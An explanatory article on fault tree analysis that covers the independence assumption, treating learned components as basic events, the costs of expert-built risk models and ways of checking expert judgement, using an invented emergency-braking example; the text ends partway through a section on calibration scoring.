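# Expert-built and data-driven safety models: cost, expert judgement and the independence assumption in AI-assisted systems

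## What are a fault tree, the independence assumption and a data-driven safety model?

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how failures of individual parts can combine to make a whole system fail. Engineers draw fault trees to find the weak points of a design and estimate how often the system will fail. In *Fuzzy Fault Trees*, Dang, Peterseim and colleagues (2025) list nuclear power plants, self-driving cars and aeroplanes among the systems that industry assesses this way. Specialists usually build the tree by hand and supply many of its numbers from their judgement, which makes it an expert-built (or handcrafted) safety model. A data-driven safety model takes its structure or numbers from recorded or simulated behaviour.

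Calculating a probability from a fault tree usually relies on the independence assumption, which says that one part's failure does not change the probability of any other part failing. This allows the probabilities to be multiplied. Engineers developed the method for parts such as relays, pumps and valves, but now must also apply it to systems with a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images.

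Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in a safety study of the Minuteman missile's launch controls, dated 15 September 1962. A year later, Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* used them to calculate the probability of an inadvertent launch. Boeing then adapted the technique to aircraft, with its *Fault Tree for Safety* as a guide for managers and designers.

### The parts of the tree

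A fault tree starts with the top event, the one unwanted system event that the tree explains. The analyst works backwards from it, asking at each step what would cause the event above, until every branch ends in a basic event, a failure that is assigned a probability and not broken down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Under Boeing's aircraft guide, the analyst uses an OR gate if an event would by itself cause the next higher event. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient for the higher event and uses an AND gate.

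Take an invented emergency braking system. The car has a camera whose network detects pedestrians, a radar that also detects them, and a brake. The top event is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. That happens if the camera network and the radar both miss the pedestrian, or if the brake fails:

```
Car fails to brake for a pedestrian   (top event)
└─ OR
   ├─ Brake fails                     (basic event B)
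   └─ AND
      ├─ Camera network misses        (basic event C)
      └─ Radar misses                 (basic event R)
```

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if the top event no longer follows when any member is removed. The braking system has two minimal cut sets, {C, R} and {B}. This list is useful even without probabilities. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's manual on the method, point out that a minimal cut set with a single member identifies a part that can make the system fail on its own, which here is the brake. They also treat a cut set of identical parts as a warning, because one manufacturing defect could make them all fail at once.

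According to the same handbook, a fault tree covers only one top event and the faults that the analyst judges realistic. A car that brakes hard when the road ahead is empty, possibly with a lorry behind it, has also failed, but that failure needs a separate tree from the one above. Each event in a tree either happens or does not, so if the camera network detects the pedestrian half a second late, someone has to decide whether that counts as a miss.

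### Where independence enters

To get a probability for the top event, number the basic events and write $b_i = 1$ if event $i$ occurs and $b_i = 0$ if it does not. The gates then turn each list of ones and zeros into a verdict $S(b)$, which is 1 if the system fails. For the braking system, $S(b) = (b_C \wedge b_R) \vee b_B$. If $p_i$ is the probability of basic event $i$, Dang and colleagues give the probability of the top event as

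$$P(\text{top}) = \sum_{b\,:\,S(b)=1} \;\prod_i p_i^{\,b_i}\,(1-p_i)^{1-b_i}.$$

The exponents select the factor for each event, which is $p_i$ if the event occurs in that combination and $1-p_i$ if it does not. The sum runs over all the combinations in which the system fails. Adding their probabilities is valid however the parts are linked, since no two combinations can happen on the same occasion. Multiplying the factors within a combination requires the events to be independent. The chance of "camera misses, radar misses, brake works" equals the product of three separate probabilities only if none of the three events changes the odds of the others.

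Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, starts one step earlier, with the rule for an AND gate that holds in every case:

$$P(C \wedge R) = P(C)\cdot P(R \mid C).$$

Here $P(R \mid C)$ is the probability that the radar misses a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed. Under independence it equals $P(R)$, which gives the usual product. Assuming independence therefore means assuming that the radar is no more likely to miss the pedestrians the camera network missed than pedestrians in general.

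Dang and colleagues call the independence of basic events a standard assumption and justify it by saying that the gates capture all the dependencies. If a single power supply feeds both sensors, for example, the analyst can draw "power supply fails" as a separate basic event and connect it to both branches, and the remaining events may well be independent. This justification depends on the analyst having thought of every shared cause. If one is missing, the formula still produces a number, and nothing in the result reveals the omission.

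A fault tree does not require the independence assumption. Early fault trees had a third gate, INHIBIT, which passes a fault upwards with a stated conditional probability. The aircraft guide uses it for a steering malfunction that pushes the aircraft off the runway only if the push exceeds what the pilot can correct. NASA's handbook similarly models a fuel explosion with an AND gate whose inputs are a hydrazine leak, the leak being large enough given that it occurs, and ignition given a leak of that size. Multiplying these probabilities is correct without independence because each is conditional on the events before it. Analysts assume independence by default when they have no conditional probability to use.

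### The braking example in numbers

Suppose that, per demand, the camera network misses with probability 0.01, the radar with probability 0.02, and the brake fails with probability 0.00001. A demand is one occasion on which the car ought to brake for a pedestrian. All three numbers are invented. With three basic events there are eight combinations, of which five end in the top event:

| Camera network | Radar | Brake | Product | Probability |
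|---|---|---|---|---|
| misses | misses | works | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.99999 | 0.000199998 |
| detects | detects | fails | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.00001 | 0.000009702 |
| misses | detects | fails | 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.00001 | 0.000000098 |
| detects | misses | fails | 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.00001 | 0.000000198 |
| misses | misses | fails | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.00001 | 0.000000002 |

The total is 0.000209998, or about 0.00021: roughly one failure to brake in 4,800 demands.

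This method is impractical for large trees because the number of combinations doubles with every added basic event. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe the usual shortcut: multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set, then add the products. For the car, this gives 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.00001 = 0.00021. The result is too high by two billionths because the shortcut counts twice the case in which everything fails. Jahanian calls this the rare-event approximation and shows that it never underestimates the probability.

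That guarantee applies to adding probabilities but not to multiplying them. If the two sensors tend to miss the same pedestrians, 0.01 × 0.02 is too low, by up to a factor of fifty. By 1963, Boeing's engineers had noticed that when the same failure appears in two branches of a tree, combining the branches at an OR gate makes the final probability too large, which is the safe direction, while combining them at an AND gate makes it too small. They corrected for this by simplifying the logic before calculating. Suppose one branch fails if A or B occurs, the other fails if A and C occur, and the two meet at an AND gate. Multiplying the branch probabilities counts A twice, but simplifying the logic first reduces the expression to "A and C", which counts A once. This works when the shared failure appears in the tree under one name, but it can't correct for a shared cause that nobody included.

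The cut set {C, R} contributes about 95 per cent of the 0.00021, and the brake contributes the remaining 5 per cent. A brake that never failed would lower the result only to 0.0002, whereas a perfect camera network would lower it to 0.00001. Such an imbalance is normal. According to the NASA handbook, fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the top-event probability in many past analyses. In the braking system, the dominant contribution is a product of two sensor error rates, so the result is only about as reliable as the assumption that those errors are independent.

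### What experts supply and what data supply

A safety model needs three kinds of information: its structure, the probabilities of the basic events, and the dependence between events. The structure consists of the events and the gates that join them. The dependence is the information needed to replace $P(R)$ with $P(R \mid C)$. Each kind can come from people or from records, so one model can be partly expert-built and partly data-driven.

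Experts mostly decide the structure of a fault tree, but the available data influence it from an early stage. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US nuclear regulator's manual, describes two boundaries that the analyst must choose. The outer boundary determines what belongs to the system, for example whether a telephone ends at the handset, the wall socket or the exchange. The inner boundary, called the limit of resolution, determines how far the analyst breaks the system down. For a probability calculation, the handbook recommends stopping at failures for which data are obtainable. If the brake's maker keeps failure records for the complete unit but not for its seals and valves, then "brake fails" is a sensible place to stop. The NASA handbook uses the maxim "too much detail, too much uncertainty" to warn analysts against going further.

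Language models can also write the first draft of a fault tree's structure. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models diagnose faults, contains 126 fault trees from 24 fields of maintenance, with an average of 140 nodes each. Human experts wrote three of the trees. Language models drafted the rest, using the expert trees as examples, and experts then reviewed the drafts. The branches end in repair instructions rather than the probabilities a safety analyst would put there, so the trees describe only structure.

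Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the possible sources for the probabilities. Mission records of the same component come first, then mission records of a similar design, followed by life tests, the supplier's data and in-house databases, with standard reliability handbooks last. They also print a table with a sample of the failure rates used in the Space Shuttle's risk assessment, which they say combine historical data with expert input. For a burst disk in the Shuttle's auxiliary power units, the table lists no failures and no exposure, yet gives a rate of 0.0000255. It gives the same figure for the disk failing to burst, per demand, and for the disk leaking, per hour, so the figure looks much more like a generic value than a measurement. The table does show the uncertainty, with an error factor of 15, meaning that the upper end of the plausible range is 15 times the median.

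When experts disagree outright, the analyst can carry their different estimates through the calculation. Dang and colleagues do this with fuzzy numbers, which replace a single probability with a set of candidate values, each with a degree of trust. If one radar specialist estimated 0.01 and another 0.04, the result for the braking system would be 0.00011 or 0.00041, and the analyst should report both, each with its degree of trust.

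Data on dependence between failures are the input most often missing. A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more parts fail, and the NASA handbook treats data on such failures as a separate item that the analyst has to find. These data most commonly take the form of a beta factor, the fraction of a part's failure rate that comes from causes it shares with other parts. Specialised data exist for some components, but the analyst often just enters a deliberately high value and checks whether it affects the probability of the top event.

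No such catalogue helps much with the camera and the radar, and separate tests of the two sensors cannot establish $P(R \mid C)$. Even if the suppliers accurately measure miss rates of 0.01 for the camera and 0.02 for the radar, estimating $P(R \mid C)$ requires testing both sensors on the same pedestrians, many times. Ten thousand shared demands would yield about a hundred misses by the camera network, and if independence held, the radar would also miss about two of those.

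How a model represents such a number depends on the model's form. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on statistically valid testing of AI systems, makes the usual distinction between independent causes of failure, which one can estimate one at a time, and dependent causes, which commonly require something like a Markov model. A Markov model follows a system as it moves from state to state. One could also use a Bayesian network, a graph in which every event has a table of its probabilities for each state of the events it depends on. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) notes that Bayesian networks generalise fault trees. In a Bayesian network, an AND gate is a table containing only zeros and ones. To link the two sensors, one draws an arrow from C to R and gives the radar two miss probabilities instead of one. Each entry in such a table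 is a frequency that one could in principle count, which is part of the appeal of Bayesian networks for learning a model from data.

Most real models mix the sources, and the Shuttle's rates do so within a single table. When a safety model is presented as data-driven, it helps to ask which parts came from data. A model that multiplies the measured miss rates of both sensors without checking that the misses are independent takes its probabilities from data but only assumes independence.

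### A learned component as a basic event

In the tree, "camera network misses, 0.01" looks just like "brake fails, 0.00001". The two numbers mean rather different things.

For hardware, the textbook route to a probability starts from a failure rate $\lambda$, in failures per hour, and an exposure time $t$:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t \quad \text{for small } \lambda t.$$

A constant $\lambda$ is the standard choice. According to the NASA handbook, it assumes that the part does not age and that early testing has removed every defective unit, so the remaining failures are random. Boeing made random failure a ground rule of its missile analysis in 1963.

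The formula for a constant failure rate assumes that a component does not wear out and that its failures occur at random moments. A trained network with fixed weights meets the first condition better than any real brake, but it does not meet the second, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. Longer operation does not bring it closer to failure, so the formula's $t$ has no bearing on whether it fails. Repair is also different. Boeing's plan gave each failure a duration, which was 48 hours for one that normal maintenance would find and fix. A blind spot in a network is present from the first day and in any replacement copy, and it remains until somebody retrains the network.

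What varies is the input. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the car meets input $x$ in use; this distribution is the operational profile. Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the network misses the pedestrian in $x$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$p_C = \sum_x \pi(x)\, m(x).$$

The miss probability therefore depends on driving conditions as well as the network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the network misses 0.5 per cent of pedestrians by day and 3 per cent at night, and that a fifth of all demands come at night. The average is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.01, the figure in the tree. For a delivery firm that does three fifths of its driving after dark, the average becomes 0.02. If darkness does not affect the radar, the top-event probability nearly doubles, from 0.00021 to 0.00041, although no part of the car has changed.

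Hardware failure rates also depend on operating conditions. Boeing's aircraft guide says that an engine fails more often at full power than at idle, and plots a component's failure rate across ten stages from engine start to shutdown. Engineers know what stresses an engine and can name the stages in advance, but nobody has such a list for a camera network, which seems a large difference. The network's misses might cluster on crouching figures or on glare from a wet road, rather than by day and night, which would be the natural guess. An average over the wrong categories would not show that the operating profile had changed.

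A learned component can still go into a fault tree, as *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows with a learned sign detector. The paper defines the detector's failure probability as the long-run share of wrong responses to images drawn at random from the input space. Under that definition, a miss is equivalent to a random failure with a constant probability per image. Several images then go into a vote, which the paper compares to a voting gate with one basic event per image. The paper acknowledges that this model has limits. In the best case the component is systematically right, and in the worst case it is systematically wrong, so the detector keeps failing and the vote rejects the sign.

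The braking example can show the difference between those descriptions. Suppose the camera network checks three images of each pedestrian and reports the pedestrian if it finds them in at least two. If it has a 0.06 probability of missing the pedestrian in each image, and the misses are independent, it fails to report the pedestrian with probability 3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³, or about 0.01. But three images taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If the network always misses the pedestrian in either all three images or none, the vote doesn't reduce the probability of a miss, so the basic event has probability 0.06 and the top event about 0.0012.

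## Why does an expert-built fault tree take so much time and money?

An engineer could draw the braking system's three-event tree in a few minutes. Trees for real systems have thousands of events, and drawing them is probably the smaller part of the work. Someone has to find out how each part can fail, get others to agree, and keep the tree up to date as the design changes.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divides fault tree analysis into four steps: choose the top event, find the combinations of events that cause it, break those down into basic events, and extract the minimal cut sets. An industrial analysis also needs failure data, a review, and revisions for as long as the system is in use.

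### The work, step by step

The team starts by agreeing on the top event, which takes thought because different failures of the same device can need different trees. *Automated fault tree learning from continuous-valued sensor data* (Verkuil, Budde and Bucur, 2022) gives the example of a domestic heater, where "heater does not start" and "heater stops after short operation" can have completely different causes. The team also has to decide what belongs to the system. If a car's driver does, the safety engineer and the braking engineers need a human-factors specialist to join them. Such specialists tend to work separately. In the certification of commercial aircraft, human factors and system safety still mostly run in parallel, according to *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment* (Sun, Gautham and colleagues, 2022).

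Next, the safety engineer traces causes downwards, asking the people who know each part. A brake engineer knows how a valve sticks, and the network's developers know which images it handled poorly. Some causes don't follow any designed connection. Sun and colleagues mention engine bursts and electromagnetic interference, where a fault in one component damages another that it should never interact with. Finding these causes requires someone who knows the physical layout. In the car, coolant might drip onto a connector shared by both sensors' cables, although the circuit diagram shows two separate cables.

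Reliability engineers then look for a probability for each basic event, and each component must be defined the same way in the tree as in the failure records. When the Swiss nuclear plant Gösgen rebuilt its risk model, the team aligned its component boundaries with those in a German reliability database (Kancev, Dirksen and colleagues, 2022, *Development of a new plant-specific, full-scope industrial-scale L1/L2 PSA-model*).

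Calculation needs an analyst and suitable software, but it is fast by comparison. In *Enhancement of Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools*, Vedros, Boring and colleagues (2021) timed a model they describe as representative of a typical nuclear plant's. It has 14,343 basic events and 28,452 gates. Each run took about 13 minutes and kept 92,163 cut sets after discarding those below a cutoff of 10⁻¹¹. Even so, Vedros and colleagues call speed the most discussed issue in this kind of software, because plants now use their models for many more purposes.

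Outside specialists review the model, and its builders correct the errors they find. After that, each time the design changes, someone has to work out which events, gates and numbers the change affects.

### Measured costs

Many papers say that building fault trees is slow, but few measure how long it takes. Verkuil and colleagues write that the discussions and revisions take "weeks or months". Linard, Bucur and Stoelinga (2019), in *Fault Trees from Data*, call the effort a key bottleneck and note that industrial trees often contain thousands of gates. Both claims are plausible, but neither comes with figures for working hours or budgets.

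The American nuclear industry has published actual figures. They cover probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), plant-wide models that combine many fault trees with event trees, which set out what can follow an initial fault. In a letter to the regulator for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy body, Bradley (2012), in *NEI Comments on Fukushima Near-Term Task Force Recommendation 1*, argued that the regulator had significantly underestimated the cost of such models. The letter came with a one-page table, *PRA Cost Summary*, which gives the following ranges, converted here to thousands of dollars:

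| Cost | Internal events | Fire | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 600 to 4,000 | 1,500 to 4,000 | 1,500 to 3,500 |
| Peer review | 90 to 150 | 350 to 625 | 150 to 250 |
| Resolving the findings | 75 to 250 | 130 to 500 | 200 to 250 |
| Maintenance per year | 125 to 150 | 50 to 250 | 100 to 150 |

Developing all three models would therefore cost between 3.6 and 11.5 million dollars. Review and corrections would add about 1 to 2 million, and maintenance 275,000 to 550,000 a year. The low estimate for internal events, 600,000 dollars, comes from plants that upgraded an existing model, so building one from scratch probably costs a good deal more. Maintaining that model for twenty years would cost another 2.5 to 3 million, which is comparable to the cost of building it.

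The institute that supplied the figures was an interested party, since it represented the companies that would pay for the models and was arguing about rules that might require more of them. Bradley states that the costs reflect experience, but according to a note to the table, the cost of resolving earthquake-review findings is an estimate. The totals also include work well beyond drawing fault trees, such as fire modelling.

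Dividing these development costs by the 14,343 basic events in the benchmark of Vedros and colleagues gives roughly 250 to 800 dollars per event. This estimate is crude because it combines figures from different plants and years. At an assumed 150 dollars an hour, that would be about two to five hours of specialist time per event, which seems believable because someone has to identify, define, find data for and document each one.

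Few public figures show how much time and money fault trees take in aerospace and rail. Controlled experiments record time, but only on small tasks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students, in three groups of seven, analyse the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They compared fault trees with two other methods, including Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe control actions even where no part has failed. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than fault trees, but it took inexperienced analysts longer. So fault trees are not unusually slow among safety methods, at least for beginners working on small systems.

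Large models can also fall far behind the systems they describe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a full risk study of a two-reactor plant after a 2011 staff paper. A volume of the study published in September 2025 still describes the plant as it was in 2012 and does not reflect its current design. The NRC added a sensitivity analysis with newer equipment and assumptions to bring the results closer to the present plant.

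### Generating trees from experts' rules

Engineers have tried to automate the tracing of causes since the 1970s. The survey *Fault Tree Construction* (Lim and Gascard, June 2025) classifies the methods by their starting point. Knowledge-based methods start from rules that experts write about components and their failures. Model-based methods start from a description of the system in a specialised modelling language. Data-driven methods learn the tree from records of normal and failed behaviour.

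A decision table is a simple form for an expert's rules. It lists what a component puts out for each combination of its inputs and its own condition. Suppose the braking system also has a controller that sends the brake command:

| Camera reports pedestrian | Radar reports pedestrian | Controller | Brake command |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes or no | yes or no | failed | not sent |
| no | no | works | not sent |
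| yes | yes or no | works | sent |
| no | yes | works | sent |

To explain "brake command not sent", the algorithm looks up the rows with that output and joins them with an OR gate. Within each row, it joins the relevant conditions with an AND gate. The first row becomes a basic event, "controller failed". The second becomes "no report from the camera and no report from the radar". The algorithm then repeats these steps with the camera and radar tables, and continues until it reaches the system boundary.

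A directed graph holds similar knowledge. Its nodes are quantities such as brake pressure, and its arrows show how a disturbance in one affects another. Lim and Gascard consider these graphs very suitable for process plants and control loops, but inconvenient for quantities with many discrete values, because the graph can become very large. Experts can instead write a small fault tree for each type of component, and software joins the trees along the plant's connections. Lim and Gascard note that one such method, which Taylor published in 1982, still needs manual pruning and misses some hazards.

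All these methods save the work of tracing and joining. Analysts can also reuse a radar's table or small tree for every car that has that radar, provided the radar fails in the same ways in each. Someone must still write the tables and check that they are complete, since an algorithm that follows an incomplete table produces an incomplete tree.

The Gösgen project shows how much preparation can be needed before a tool can generate a fault tree. Its tool descends from KB3, a tool developed by the French electricity company EDF that Lim and Gascard class as knowledge-based. The team first wrote two libraries of component definitions, one hydraulic and one electrical. For each function of a system, they marked the piping diagram in colours that stood for failure modes such as "fails to open" or "leaks". They also built a database of each component's failure modes, power supply, cooling and membership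 of a common-cause group. Scripts then imported much of this into the tool, but someone still had to define the top event and add rules for matters the libraries did not cover, such as maintenance.

Kancev and colleagues report that EDF gained 40 to 80 per cent in productivity with its version, but they give no study or baseline. Taken literally, that gain would cut the hours for the same work by about 29 to 44 per cent. They make a stronger case for consistency and later updates, because a correction to a component's definition can carry through to every tree the team regenerates.

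### Generating trees from design models

Model-based methods reuse descriptions that engineers may already have made for the design. In Simulink, for example, engineers draw a system as connected blocks and simulate it. The drawing shows that the camera and the radar feed the controller, but it usually doesn't show how each block fails. A safety engineer therefore adds a note to the radar block saying "no output if the radar fails or its power supply fails". The software starts at the top event, follows the connections backwards, and combines the notes into a tree. If the designers reroute a connection, they can regenerate the tree instead of redrawing it by hand.

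Other languages require different additions. SysML, a general language for system diagrams, shows functions and structure. Lim and Gascard describe a 2014 method that derives a preliminary tree from these diagrams, and experts then refine the tree. In AltaRica, engineers describe each component as a set of states and the events that move it between them. One method computes every state the system can reach, then works out which events lead to the unwanted ones. This can take a lot of computation, since twenty components with two states each allow about a million combinations. AADL, a language for the architecture of embedded computers, has an extension for recording failure data. Lim and Gascard find AADL less suitable for complex systems outside that field.

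Some limitations add work and can also make the results wrong. In one Simulink method, an engineer has to enter a component that performs several functions as if it were several components. If the software treats those copies as independent, it counts one failure several times, which makes the result at an AND gate too low.

Certification also influences which trees the tools produce. *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) explains that companies need static fault trees or failure tables to certify their systems. Static trees ignore the order in which parts fail. Dynamic trees can represent that order, for example when a spare takes over only after the main part has failed, but companies rarely use them. Lim and Gascard find few methods for building dynamic trees automatically.

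Better notation alone may not help much. Component fault trees divide a large tree into smaller ones, each belonging to a component, so that they fit more easily into a design model. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and academia used both component and ordinary fault trees on avionics tasks. The numbers of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

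Sun and colleagues explain that automation leaves so much work to specialists because identifying hazards and their causes is exploratory and relies on expert knowledge. A model can organise hazards and causes and help engineers trace them between levels of a design, but many model-based methods take the hazards or causes as given. Language models might eventually take over part of the specialists' work, and Ma's *A Comparative Study of PRA Methodologies for Light-Water and Advanced Reactors* describes a project at Idaho National Laboratory to automate the building of risk models with them.

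Lim and Gascard similarly conclude that both older approaches take considerable manual effort and produce a tree only as complete and accurate as the information the experts provide. The main advantage of these approaches is that experts can describe a system while it is still a design, whereas a method that learns from operating data has to wait until the system is running and enough failures have occurred, which may take a long time in a very reliable system. For the car, an early tree shows that the two sensors dominate the risk while engineers can still add another sensor by changing a drawing rather than recalling vehicles. That makes the expense easier to justify, even if the first probabilities are rough.

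### Retraining a learned component

Linard and colleagues point out that a weakness of model-based generation is that someone has to revise the model when a company replaces components or changes how they interact, because the failure modes and their probabilities change. A retrained camera network counts as a replaced component, although the car's hardware and wiring stay the same. Generating the tree again from the design model would produce the same gates as before, but the failure probabilities need attention, and a design model does not contain them.

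Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network and its miss rate falls from 0.01 to 0.008. Entering the new rate takes a minute and lowers the top-event probability from 0.00021 to 0.00017, if the sensors' misses are independent. But retraining may also have changed which pedestrians the network misses. If the radar misses 10 per cent of those pedestrians, instead of the 2 per cent it misses overall, the top-event probability becomes 0.008 × 0.1 + 0.00001 = 0.00081. The car would then fail to brake almost four times as often as the old tree predicted, even though the network misses fewer pedestrians.

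To find this out, the manufacturer has to test both sensors on the same pedestrians again. A brake whose design hasn't changed needs no such test, because its old failure records still apply. If the manufacturer retrains the network every month, it has to repeat the test twelve times a year, along with whatever review each change requires.

Stored recordings can make the test much cheaper. If the manufacturer has kept synchronised camera and radar data, it can run the new network on the old images and compare its misses with the radar's, without any more driving. This works only if the recordings stay out of the training data and still resemble the roads where the cars drive. However, the recordings in which the old network missed pedestrians are the ones developers would most like to train on.

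Sometimes retraining changes the tree itself. If the new network also detects cyclists and the controller starts to brake for them, the analysts have to add a top event and trace its causes from the beginning.

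## How can anyone tell whether the experts' judgement is right?

An expert-built fault tree can have the wrong structure, usually because a cause is missing, or the wrong numbers, and these errors need different checks. A reviewer can find a missing cause without knowing any failure rates, for example by noticing that coolant can drip onto a connector shared by both sensors. But someone has to test the radar to check an estimate that it misses 2 per cent of pedestrians.

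The experts' fault tree could be checked against what happens on the road, but a rare top event produces very few failures to compare with it. The braking system's tree gives 0.00021 failures per demand. If that is right, a car has an 81 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure. If the true figure is 0.00081, almost four times as high, the chance is still 44 per cent. A record with no failures is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. If both figures were a thousand times smaller, the same record would be almost equally likely under either.

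Investigators can learn more from failures, particularly about the tree's structure. If they trace the first failure to a wet connector that the tree doesn't include, they have proved that it lacked a cause. They haven't proved that the estimate of 0.00021 was too low, because an early failure can happen even if the estimate is correct. Ordinary tests are enough to check frequent basic events, such as the camera network's misses. Experts' judgement matters most, and is hardest to check, for events too rare to count and causes that nobody has listed.

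### Two disputes over rare disasters

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, people at NASA disagreed by a factor of a thousand about the chance of losing a Shuttle. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, gives estimates from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

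The flight record could not have settled this argument before Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79 per cent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and almost 100 per cent at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, so the safe flights did little to distinguish the two estimates. The loss of the 25th was about a thousand times more likely under the engineers' estimate. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers' estimate gives an expected 1.35 losses, while the managers' gives about one chance in a million of losing two or more. NASA changed the design after each accident, so the risk was not the same on every flight, but no plausible correction for that would make the managers' estimate credible.

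Reviewers of the first big reactor risk study had no comparable record to judge it by. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a history from the American Nuclear Society, recounts that earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent. Before the study, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

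In July 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) followed in September 1978. Lewis explained its main finding in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The group had no reason to believe that the study overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure that it greatly understated the uncertainty. Lewis agreed when the interviewer asked whether the findings might be right but there was no way to measure whether they were.

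The NRC (1979) replied with a policy statement on 18 January that withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes another passage in which the NRC declines to regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. The industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that they were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4 at most, and were probably quite pessimistic. That may well be true, but this bound is also an expert judgement, and it came from the companies that ran the reactors.

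Lewis's complaint was about the range around the estimate, which can matter as much as the estimate itself. A regulator might approve the braking system if the estimate were 0.00021 give or take a factor of two, but would probably ask for more tests if the factor were twenty.

### Giving one system to several teams

A second team can repeat the analysis to check the experts' judgement without waiting for an accident. If two competent teams reach very different results for the same system, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams may have left out the same cause.

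The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, organised a series of such tests in the 1980s, starting with Amendola's Systems Reliability Benchmark Exercise. Poucet's *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (1991) explains that the centre wanted to measure the uncertainties in probabilistic risk assessment on realistic problems. Later exercises covered common-cause failures, human error and sequences of events in an accident. In the common-cause exercise, ten teams worked on the same problems about the auxiliary feedwater system of the German reactor Grohnde and then compared their results (*European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, 1987). Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the human error exercise, according to Poucet's *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (1988).

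When two teams get different results, the results alone don't show why. Suppose one team gets 0.00021 for the braking system. A second team assumes that the radar misses 4 per cent of pedestrians instead of 2, and adds a wet shared connector to the tree with probability 0.0001. It gets 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.00001 + 0.0001 = 0.00051. If the organisers ask the second team to use its own numbers in the first team's tree, the result is 0.00041. Two thirds of the gap came from the radar figure and one third from the structure. Without this extra round, the teams might argue about the connector and overlook the radar figure, which had the larger effect.

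Results can also differ because of the method of analysis. In an American study of human reliability analysis, which estimates how often operators make mistakes, several teams applied each method. The NRC explains that comparing those teams separated the analysts' effects from the methods' effects, and showed which parts of a method analysts tend to apply differently. *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* describes ASSURANCE, a similar European project in the chemical industry, whose partners analysed a single reference plant to find out how uncertainties affect the final result and the decisions based on it.

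A more recent comparison shows that groups of experts can differ widely on a single number. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a preliminary study of how much a language model would help an attacker develop malware, in which two panels of security experts estimated the attacker's chance of success with models of increasing ability. Both panels expected more success with more capable models, but Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A gap of that size would be serious in the car. If one panel estimated that the radar misses 10 per cent of the pedestrians the camera network has missed, and another estimated 27 per cent, the top-event probability would be 0.00101 with the first estimate and 0.00271 with the second.

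### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. When the experts disagree, an analyst can average their answers or try to find out whose answers deserve more weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, a form of expert elicitation, does the latter. As Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) put it, the model treats experts as statistical hypotheses, so data can provide evidence against them.

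The data come from seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For the radar, one could ask: "In last year's trial in heavy rain, what percentage of the test dummies did the radar miss?" The expert gives three values. The true answer should have a 5 per cent chance of lying below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of lying below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of lying below the highest. These values create four intervals, which should contain the true answers in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. Over $N$ seed questions, let $s_k$ be the share of true answers that actually fell into interval $k$. The mismatch is

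$$D(s,p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k},$$

where an empty interval contributes zero. The calibration score turns this mismatch into a probability:

$$\text{Cal} = 1 - F_3\big(2N\,D(s,p)\big).$$

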